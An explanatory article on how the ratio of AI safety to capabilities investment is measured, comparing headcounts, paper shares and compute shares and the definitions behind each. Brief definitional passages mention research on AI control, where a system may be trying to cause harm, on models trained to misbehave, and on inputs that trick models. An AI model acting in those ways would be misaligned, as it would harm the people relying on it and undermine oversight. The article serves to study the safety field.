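# The ratio of safety to capabilities investment in AI

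## What does a comparison of AI safety and capabilities investment compare?

AI safety work is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Capabilities work is meant to make AI systems do more, or work better or more cheaply. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies compare the resources that go into each, sometimes as a ratio (the number of people or dollars on capabilities for every one on safety) and sometimes as the percentage that goes to safety. Some cite the result as evidence that the world neglects safety. Others want to include such a comparison in rules on how fast companies may develop AI.

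The published figures seem to contradict one another. Aschenbrenner (2023) estimated in the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that the world had perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, or roughly 300 to 1. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.) The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, reported in *The state of global AI research* that safety makes up 2% of AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development (R&D), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

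All three could be right, because one is a count of people worldwide, another is a count of papers, and Anthropic's is a measurement of chip use at one company in one week.

### Which work falls on which side

Plenty of work is clearly either safety or capabilities work. Safety work includes building a monitor that stops an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) before it deletes someone's files, and searching for inputs that trick a model into misbehaving so that its developers can fix the weakness. Capabilities work includes training a stronger successor to an existing model and inventing a model design that learns as much from half the data.

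Definitions that fall in between depend on their purpose. ETO, which wanted to map a research field, counts research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes robustness and alignment, but also bias, explainability and user training. It excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency, and most work on privacy. ETO says the definition is deliberately broad, acknowledges that no authoritative one exists, and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

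Aschenbrenner counted only alignment researchers, so someone who studies racial bias in credit scoring would probably be included in ETO's count but not in his. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports separate shares for safety research and ethics research across 69,290 conference papers, and it may classify as ethics some of the work that ETO classifies as safety.

Writers who want to limit capabilities work worry instead that companies under a limit would relabel their projects. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore class as capabilities any compute that improves capabilities at all, even when the same work also makes models safer. ("Pacing" is their word for deliberately slowing AI development.) Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest robust rule would be to count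 everything an AI company does as capabilities. They choose a narrower rule, partly so that companies can still put compute into safety, but they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work.

So ETO could count a project, such as a method that makes a model more reliable on unfamiliar data, as safety while Dean and Larsen count it as capabilities, and neither would be wrong. ETO's rule errs towards a large safety count and Dean and Larsen's towards a large capabilities count, so readers need to know which rule produced a percentage to tell which way it is skewed.

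### People, papers, money and compute

The number of people working on each is the easiest measure to picture. Careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year, or several part-time workers who add up to that. A first-year student still counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and whoever does the counting has to decide how to classify an engineer who maintains computers for both safety and capabilities researchers.

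Anyone can check a count of papers by repeating it. But the count leaves out research that companies don't publish, and it gives a minor paper the same weight as a famous one.

Salaries, chips and buildings can all be measured in money, but it is hard to tell how much of that money goes to safety. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, divides company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, and safety spending is spread across all four categories.

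Compute can be stated in chip-hours or in the money paid for them. A new chip does far more computation in an hour than an old one, so Dean and Larsen convert compute to a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Compute appeals to people who want to check what companies report, because chips are physical and their use leaves records. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

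The compute share is still a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, and that the compute share therefore cannot represent all of its safety work. A company could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and give them 6% of its research compute, so a critic and a spokesman could quote different figures for its safety investment and both be accurate.

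### Ratio and share

If S is safety resources and C is capabilities resources, both in the same unit, the capabilities-to-safety ratio is C/S and the safety share is S/(S + C). If the ratio is r to 1, the share is 1/(r + 1), because safety gets one part out of r + 1. Conversely, a share of s means a ratio of (1 − s)/s to 1.

| Capabilities-to-safety ratio | Safety share, S/(S + C) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
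| 2 to 1 | 33.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 300 to 1 | 0.33% |
| 2,000 to 1 | 0.05% |

The extra 1 in the formula hardly matters at the bottom of the table, where "300 to 1" and "one in 300" are practically the same, but it matters a good deal near the top. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that safety and ethical use should get a third or more of any AI R&D budget. If the rest of the budget is all capabilities work, a third is a ratio of 2 to 1. Recording it as 3 to 1 would reduce the proposed minimum to a quarter.

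A more serious confusion comes from a third quantity, S/T, where T is a wider total that includes work that is neither safety nor capabilities. Gan, an economist, models a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The ratio of capabilities to safety is 50/5, or 10 to 1. Safety's share is 9.1% of research compute (5/55) but only 5% of all compute. A reader who knows only the 5% and converts it with the formula above gets 19 to 1, nearly double the true ratio.

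Two of the figures at the start are also shares of a total, so they give only an upper limit on the ratio of capabilities to safety. ETO's 2% is safety's share of all AI research, which includes papers that are neither safety nor capabilities, such as those that apply an existing image classifier to crop disease without making AI more capable. The ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers on ETO's count is therefore below 49 to 1, and how far below depends on how many papers are neither. Anthropic's 6% likewise means that the ratio within its R&D compute is at most about 16 to 1.

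Sources also differ on whether "AI R&D" includes safety research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report "AI R&D" and "safety R&D" as separate classes, alongside the compute that serves outside users, whereas Anthropic's figure counts safety as part of AI R&D. Dividing safety by a total that excludes it gives S/C. If all the rest of Anthropic's AI R&D were capabilities work, its S/C would be 6.4% instead of 6%, a negligible difference. For a company that devoted a third of its research to safety, excluding safety from the total would give 50%, and including it would give 33%.

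### Research and customers

AI companies use chips to develop models and to run them for paying customers and their own staff. Running a model is called inference. When two figures for the same company differ, the most common reason is that only one includes customer use in the total.

Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure that shows how the same allocation of compute can produce different safety shares, depending on what counts as safety and what total it is compared with. Their imaginary company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D and 4% on R&D with little or no effect on capabilities. Another 4% runs classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, 21% serves customers (including 2% whose results feed back into training), and 7% sits idle. If the 4% of non-capabilities R&D is all safety research, safety gets 5.9% of R&D compute but 4% of all compute. If the misuse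 classifiers also count, because they prevent harm even though running them isn't research, safety gets 8% of all compute.

The ratio for money also depends on which spending safety is compared with. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. A hypothetical safety budget of $200 million would be 4.9% of training expenses and 2.1% of total expenses.

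A total that includes the compute used to serve customers also changes for reasons unrelated to research. If the customers of Gan's model company doubled their use and the company bought the chips to serve them, safety's share of all compute would fall from 5% to 3.4%, while the ratio of capability research to safety research would stay at 10 to 1.

### Stocks, flows and growth

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of researchers employed today or the chips a company owns. A flow is an amount per period, such as papers per year or annual spending. Dividing one by the other produces a number without a clear meaning. This mistake is easy to make when comparing spending, because much AI spending is capital expenditure (capex), which buys assets that last for years. Suppose a company buys $50 billion of data centres that will last five years and spends $100 million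 a year on safety. Dividing the full purchase by annual safety spending gives a ratio of 500 to 1, while spreading the purchase over five years gives 100 to 1. Both figures overstate the ratio of capabilities to safety spending, since the data centres will also serve customers.

Growth makes a percentage hard to interpret without a date. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5% has twice as many chips after half a year. If the team's compute were fixed instead, its share would halve in that time. Gan recounts that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superhuman AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20% of the initial capacity is a little over 2% of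 the capacity two years later.

Pooling several years has a similar effect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts safety's share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences at 4.2% for 2019 to 2026 combined and 8.3% for 2026 alone. ETO's 2% figure covers research up to 2022, before the especially big jump in safety papers that ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports for 2023.

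### One company, the industry or the world

Safety research at universities and charities adds to the world's total but not to any company's. Capabilities work is also spread unevenly. According to Epoch AI, frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, do not use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Nobody can therefore scale Anthropic's 6% up to a figure for the industry or the world. Likewise, a ratio of 300 to 1 across all machine learning is compatible with one researcher in five working on safety at a particular company.

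### What to ask of any figure

To interpret a new ratio or percentage, a reader needs to know who counted what as safety, what they divided it by, and which place and year the figures cover. It matters who did the counting because a company that classifies its own projects has a stake in the result. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that vague rules for measuring cost and compute create loopholes in laws that depend on those measurements. A legal minimum for safety spending would likewise tempt companies to exploit vague definitions of safety.

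The result can depend on which week is measured. Anthropic's estimate covers eight days, and a large training run that started or finished during that time could have shifted the percentage. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would also expect its numbers to change if AI developers agreed to slow down together.

For the three figures at the start, the answers are as follows.

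| | About 300 to 1 | 2% | About 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Aschenbrenner | ETO | Anthropic |
| What counted as safety | Alignment researchers | Papers that fit a broad definition, bias and explainability included | Compute that the company attributed to safety work |
| Compared with what | Capabilities researchers in machine learning | All AI research papers | All of the company's AI R&D compute |
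| Where | The world | The world | One company |
| When | 2023 | Research up to 2022 | 13 to 20 July 2026 |

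## How many people work on capabilities for each person working on safety?

Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023 that there were about 300 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. He took the number of safety researchers from an existing count but guessed the number of capabilities researchers from attendance at a single conference, so the capabilities number is much less reliable.

### How Aschenbrenner reached 300 to 1

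The estimate of 300 safety researchers came from Stephen McAleese, who counted them in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022 he listed the organisations and university groups that did technical safety research, estimated how many full-time researchers each had, and added about 80 people who belonged to none of them. The total was 277, which he rounded to 300. His lowest guesses for all the groups add up to 99 and his highest to 558. He counted only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), so he left out, for example, people working on self-driving car safety. Aschenbrenner thought 300 was plausible, if generous.

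To estimate how many people work on capabilities, Aschenbrenner started from the 30,000 people who attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Only part of the profession attends any one conference, so he judged that at least 100,000 people worldwide did machine learning research. He didn't show how he got from 30,000 to 100,000. Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives 333, or "about 300".

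Attendance measures how many people signed up for one event. ICML was held online that year, so people could attend without traveling. Conferences like this attract students, engineers keeping up with the field, scientists who apply machine learning to their own subject, and some safety researchers. The figure also leaves out the many researchers who skipped ICML that year. It is consistent with a world total of 50,000, which would make the ratio 167 to 1, or of 300,000, which would make it 1,000 to 1.

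A bigger problem is that Aschenbrenner compared specialists with a whole profession, which raises the ratio. The 300 included only people working full time on reducing existential risk, while the 100,000 included anyone doing machine learning research. A hospital scientist who trains a model to find tumours therefore counts as a capabilities researcher, although her work does nothing to make frontier models stronger. A professor who spends half his time making models more robust also counts as a full capabilities researcher and isn't included in the safety count at all.

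McAleese had already raised this objection in 2022, after the writer Benjamin Todd compared more than 100,000 capabilities researchers with about 100 safety researchers, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. McAleese replied that his own capabilities figure would be far lower because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. Todd later said he had written his figures off the top of his head. Todd and Aschenbrenner used the same 100,000 figure for capabilities, so their ratios of 1,000 to 1 and 300 to 1 differ only because they estimated different numbers of safety researchers.

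There are two ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to compare everyone in the profession whose research concerns safety with everyone else in it. If safety's share of researchers were 2%, the same as its share of papers in ETO's data, the ratio would be 49 to 1. The other is to compare the safety specialists only with people who work on the most capable models, which requires staff numbers from the companies.

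### Aschenbrenner's figure for OpenAI

Aschenbrenner also wrote that about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees, or one in 57, worked on its scalable alignment team, which looked for ways to align models too capable for humans to supervise. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, which is consistent with the total of about 400.

One in 57 is a much larger share than one in 300, mainly because OpenAI's staff doesn't include people who apply machine learning in other fields, such as tumour research. Nearly everyone at the company was helping to build or sell frontier models. But one in 57 probably overstates the imbalance between researchers, because the 400 employees included lawyers, recruiters and office managers. Aschenbrenner noted that there were fewer researchers than employees. If half the staff did research (an invented proportion),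 the team would have made up one in 29 of the researchers.

The 7 were also only one team. McAleese's 2022 list includes an estimate of 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, with a range of 5 to 50. If 20 of its 375 employees were safety researchers, OpenAI would have had about 18 other employees for each one, a third of Aschenbrenner's figure for the same company at nearly the same time.

The figure also went out of date quickly. The Information reported later in 2023 that OpenAI had grown to 770 employees. If the team stayed at 7 people, its share of employees fell from one in 57 to one in 110 within the year.

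### How many safety researchers there are now

McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. Non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy. The largest employer on the non-technical list is the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, with 50 FTEs. Only the 600 technical FTEs should be compared with AI researchers. The other 500 are closer to the AI industry's lawyers, lobbyists and policy staff, and counting them would nearly halve the number of capabilities researchers per safety worker.

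To make the 2025 list, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web. He also used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He found 70 technical organisations, of which 67 were still active, with 604 FTEs between them. He estimated each organisation's FTEs by looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then making what he called an intuitive guess.

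The UK government's AI Security Institute has the most technical safety staff on the list, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do) has 31, Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15. The three companies together have 85, or 14% of the total, so most of the technical safety specialists counted work outside the companies that build the leading models.

Readers who knew some of the organisations corrected McAleese's figures, mostly upwards. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, said it had 18 full-time equivalents, rather than the 10 McAleese listed. His 2022 list had given it 25. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The researcher from the Center also pointed out that McAleese was really counting people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That leaves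 out academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments, and many Chinese groups.

McAleese's count also leaves out many people inside the AI companies. He included teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but conceded that a company could have many more employees who work on safety some of the time. For example, his 85 probably doesn't include an engineer on a product team who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Whether it should include her depends on whether work that also improves the product counts as safety work.

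A few of the errors instead make the safety count too high. The non-technical list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

One reader of McAleese's analysis used his past revisions to estimate how many people he had missed. In 2022, McAleese believed that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, but his 2025 data implied more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, the real number is probably 50 to 100% higher than his current total of 600, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but he also said that his new model assumes every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers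 at Google DeepMind in 2010. This assumption inflates the early years and weakens the reader's inference, but corrections from people inside the organisations still suggest that 600 is too low.

### Whether the gap is growing

McAleese's assumption also makes his growth rate too low. He fitted a curve to his data and found that technical FTEs had grown by 21% a year, but the curve starts too high. His totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply 26% a year. Those totals aren't quite comparable, because the 2022 total includes the 80 people outside the listed groups and the 2025 total includes hardly any such people. Without the 80, the count rose from 197 to 604, or 45% a year, but this overstates growth because some of the groups he added had existed all along.

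A reader who compared McAleese's chart with one for capabilities researchers concluded that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 100,000 would have become 169,000 to 196,000 by 2025. With 600 safety researchers, the worldwide ratio would then be between 280 and 330 to 1, so it may have hardly changed even though the number of safety researchers doubled. If the safety field grew by more than 40% a year, the ratio has been falling, but the data are too rough to tell.

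### Safety staff at named companies

Newer figures for the companies come from outside observers. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staffing in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. That is about 3.4%, or about 28 other employees for each person on safety.

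The average hides large differences between companies. Mentat gives OpenAI about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. It also criticizes the tally for not defining "safety role." Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, moderators who deal with abusive users, and policy staff do different jobs, and counting them all will give a much larger number than counting only the researchers.

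Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff differ widely. McAleese counted 15 technical safety FTEs there in 2025, plus 10 in governance. Half a year later, Olson's figure was about 200. She probably counted kinds of work that he didn't, since OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff eightfold in that time.

The ratios in the next table depend heavily on that choice. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an Intelligibberish blog post that drew on Olson's column. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to The Information, and 1,097 in 2025, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors.

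| Company and date | Safety staff | Counted by | All employees | Other employees per safety person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | 7 (one team) | Aschenbrenner | 400 | 56 |
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | 20 | McAleese | 375 | 18 |
| Anthropic, 2022–23 | 15 | McAleese | 85 | 5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40 | McAleese | 1,097 | 26 |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | 15 | McAleese | 4,500 | 299 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 200 | Olson | 4,500 | 22 |
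| Four companies, March 2026 | 373 | Olson | 11,000 | 28 |

The two recent rows for OpenAI differ by a factor of 14, although they have the same number of employees in them.

Anthropic's apparent fall from one safety researcher for every 5 other employees to one for every 26 is based on a weak starting estimate. McAleese had little confidence in his estimate of 15 safety researchers and gave a range of 5 to 40. Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's staff grew by 471% between 2022 and 2025, which implies about 190 employees in 2022, more than twice The Information's figure. With 190 employees, the early ratio would be one safety researcher for every 12 others. A fall is still plausible, since a company that starts to sell its models needs many people who don't do research.

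Counting named teams is riskier still, because companies reorganise them. The newsletter *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team, which was responsible for ensuring that the company's work benefited humanity. Counting those seven as OpenAI's whole safety staff would give a ratio of about 640 to 1. Intelligibberish reports that they moved to other parts of the company, so the team's closure doesn't show how much safety work stopped.

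Departures are better evidence of a real loss. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety capacity. Both reports fit McAleese's counts, which fell from 20 to 15 at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 while the company grew about tenfold.

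### One safety headcount against several denominators

The specialists would ideally be compared with capabilities researchers at frontier AI companies, but the available figures cover all employees, many of whom do no research. The same newsletter found that about 40% of job openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI were in sales and related work. Epoch AI also studied the companies' openings and found especially fast growth in technical roles that help customers use AI. It warns that openings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs, so the 40% is only a rough guide to the existing staff.

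The table below divides several totals by the same 600 technical safety FTEs. The last row reduces the four companies' staff by 40% to show how much excluding the sales force could change the ratio.

| Compared with | People | Ratio to 600 safety FTEs | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine-learning researchers, Aschenbrenner's 2023 guess | 100,000 | 167 to 1 | How rare are safety specialists in the profession? |
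| The same, after two years of growth at 30–40% | 169,000–196,000 | 280–330 to 1 | The same question, for 2025 |
| People at ICML 2021 | 30,000 | 50 to 1 | How does the safety field compare with the audience of one conference? |
| All staff at four frontier companies, March 2026 | 11,000 | 18 to 1 | How does the safety field compare with the companies whose models it studies? |
| The same, less 40% for sales | 6,600 | 11 to 1 | The same question, closer to technical staff |

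Worldwide, there are probably between 80 and 330 machine-learning researchers for each technical safety specialist. The low end assumes 1,200 safety researchers and still only 100,000 in machine learning, and the high end assumes 600 and 196,000. This ratio is useful for judging how unusual it is for a researcher to choose safety, or how many people could switch to it. Aschenbrenner used it this way when he argued that the safety field could recruit from a much larger pool of machine-learning talent.

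It is a poor guide to whether safety research can keep pace with the most capable models, since most of the 100,000 have nothing to do with building them. The last two rows are more useful for that question, and they show a much smaller gap. Once lawyers, recruiters and support staff are also excluded, probably fewer than 6,000 of the four companies' employees do capabilities research. That would mean fewer than 10 capabilities researchers for each technical safety specialist in the world. The ratio would be higher if it included Meta and the Chinese AI companies, or if it left out safety specialists who work outside the companies, many of whom cannot study the newest models before release.

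To judge a single company, both numbers have to come from that company and from the same date. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Dividing that by McAleese's 2025 count of 40 technical safety researchers would give a ratio of more than 130 to 1, but that assumes Anthropic hired thousands of people and none of them for safety. To keep the same share of staff on technical safety as in 2025, it would have needed about 190 such researchers by then. OpenAI, which planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, would need about 360 safety staff to keep the share it had in March by Olson's broader count.

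## What share of AI research papers is about safety?

Roughly 3% of the AI research published in English between 2019 and 2024 was about safety, by a broad definition. By a narrower definition, safety papers made up 8.3% of the papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. Papers are easier to count than people because they are public and dated. But there are too many to read, so both figures depend on software that uses titles and abstracts to classify papers as safety-related or not.

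### How ETO reached 2%

ETO takes its figure from the Merged Academic Corpus, a database that combines records of more than 280 million articles in every field, including preprints. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, one model first picks out the articles about AI, and a second picks out the safety articles among them.

To build the safety model, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules for making the same distinction, most of them based on particular words or dates. ETO used the rules to assign rough labels to these articles and about 15,000 others, then trained the final model on those labels.

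Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

When ETO tested the model, 73% of the articles it flagged were safety research according to human labels, and it found 80% of the safety articles in the test set. These errors partly cancel out. If the model flags 100 articles, about 73 are correct, and if those 73 are 80% of the real total, the real total is about 91. A measured share of 2% would then mean a true share of about 1.8%.

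That correction may not apply to the whole database, though, because ETO drew its labelled articles partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are much more common than in AI research as a whole. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of AI papers that aren't about safety, those errors would make up about half of a measured share of 2%.

Under ETO's broad definition, a method that keeps an image classifier accurate on blurred photographs counts as safety research. But ETO usually excludes research agendas and most policy research, and it is less likely to count a paper that mainly reframes a problem. A paper that sets out the field's open problems would therefore often not count, even if it inspired much later work.

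The count covers only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the website where it publishes the results, explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get. The Almanac also omits research that isn't public, including much military and commercial work, and ETO cannot estimate how much of it exists.

ETO has published two editions of its safety analysis. The first, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles in the same years. That makes the safety share 2.5%, a little above the 2% ETO reported, probably because both totals are rounded. The second edition found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, and ETO again put the share at about 2%.

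The editions share five of their six years, so comparing them would hardly show even a fast change in safety's share. But between 2017 and 2022, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 315%, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%. This means safety's share of each year's articles nearly doubled.

Safety articles in the second edition also averaged more citations than AI articles overall, at 28 each compared with 16. If articles were weighted by citations, safety's share would be about 3.5%.

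### A newer share from the Almanac

In 2026 ETO updated the Almanac's data to cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* doesn't give a new share for safety, but the Almanac's figures for individual countries imply one. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, implying about 56,000 in all. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles, which ETO gives as 25%, implying about 1.84 million. Safety's share is then 3.1%, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for rounding in ETO's percentages.

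Some of the rise from 2% to 3% may come from changes to the database. In the second edition, American organisations produced 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500. Their count in the new edition is lower, even though that edition drops a year with few articles and adds one with many. ETO says it has improved its data on where authors work, which could explain the fall but also means the editions aren't strictly comparable.

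In the same tables, safety's share of AI articles is 4.5% for the United States, 3.9% for Germany, 1.5% for China and 1.2% for India. China and India publish so much AI research that they pull the world average down. If research published only in Chinese resembles what Chinese organisations publish in English, including it would lower the world share further.

Among companies, the share is 9% at IBM, 7% at both Microsoft and Meta, and 3% at Alibaba. The definition of safety research is broad enough that IBM ranks first, though few people would consider it a centre of research on the dangers of frontier models.

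ETO's count of all AI articles is just as broad. Nearly 200,000 of them apply AI to medicine, while about 130,000 concern large language models, the kind of model that worries most safety researchers. These models are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Papers at three leading conferences

A 2026 study avoided this problem by looking only at the main venues for machine-learning research. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICML and two other conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes:

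- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and from misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Much of what ETO counts as safety therefore falls into the second and third classes here. The last class contains everything else, including work that may not make any system more capable, such as a proof about why neural networks learn, so the classes don't give a clean ratio of capabilities papers to safety papers.

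| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The share of AI research papers about safety rose about 25-fold in seven years, with the biggest jump between 2023 and 2024. Before 2024, it never went above 1.5%. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

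The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS because the study came out before that year's conference. The three conferences have had similar shares so far, so adding NeurIPS would probably not change the result much. If NeurIPS accepted 6,000 papers and only 6% were about safety, the 2026 share would fall to 7.6%.

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. The next three are alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended (457); resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298); and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four make up 73% of the safety papers. The study found only nine papers on control, the search for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

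The study leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so these low numbers don't prove that hardly anyone works on such topics. It therefore recommends reading the results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, rather than as a survey of the safety field.

It also acknowledges that the line between safety and neighbouring topics is fuzzy, and that the model has to draw it using only titles and abstracts. The team published the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it. They chose not to score papers by their relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed. Some of the 2,328 papers may therefore have little to do with the dangers that McAleese's safety researchers work on.

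McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at these conferences increased more than 15-fold. Most of the new papers come from people outside the organisations he counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, the team found such a link in 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text it could retrieve, though it estimates that it missed about 10% of these links.

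Many ordinary machine-learning researchers have evidently taken up safety topics. Some may also be describing work they would have done anyway as safety research, now that the subject is popular. Classifying papers by their abstracts can't separate this relabeled work from new safety work, so the 25-fold rise could overstate the growth in safety work.

### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

The two figures differ in what they count as safety, which papers they include and which years they cover. The years matter most, as a comparison over similar periods shows. Of the 22,661 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023, 215 (0.9%) were about safety. ETO's share for 2018 to 2023 was about 2%. For 2019 to 2024, the conference share was 1.9%, while the Almanac's data imply about 3%.

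So over similar years ETO's share is higher than the conference share, as expected from its broader definition. The conference figure for 2026 is higher than ETO's 2% only because it describes a later year, after most of the growth. ETO has no figure for 2026 alone. It might well be above 3%, but it wouldn't have to match 8.3%, because medical and industrial applications of AI make up so much of ETO's total.

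How safety research is defined affects its measured growth as well as its measured size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers on "responsible AI", which includes topics such as bias, and found 992 at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 29%. The narrower count of safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 101 to 370 over the same period, an increase of 266%.

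### What the "1 to 3%" measures

In a widely read paper published in *Science* in May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. The figure is a share of papers, although others have since repeated it as a share of spending. That mistake is easy to make because the estimate directly follows a complaint that far fewer resources go into safety than into making AI more powerful.

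Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for the estimate. ETO's Almanac put the share at 2% when they consulted it in February 2024, and Toner and Acharya (2022) found less than 1% in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Neither source gives 3%, and the *Science* article doesn't explain the range. The range seems to combine the two results with some allowance for error.

Toner and Acharya used a map of science that groups papers into clusters based on their citations to one another. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability, and reward learning (in which a system learns what people want instead of following a fixed objective). In 42 of the clusters made up mostly of AI papers, at least 5% of papers contained their keywords. After reading samples of titles and abstracts, they kept eight of these clusters, which contained 15,197 papers. That was 0.8% of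 the more than 1.9 million papers in all the mostly-AI clusters.

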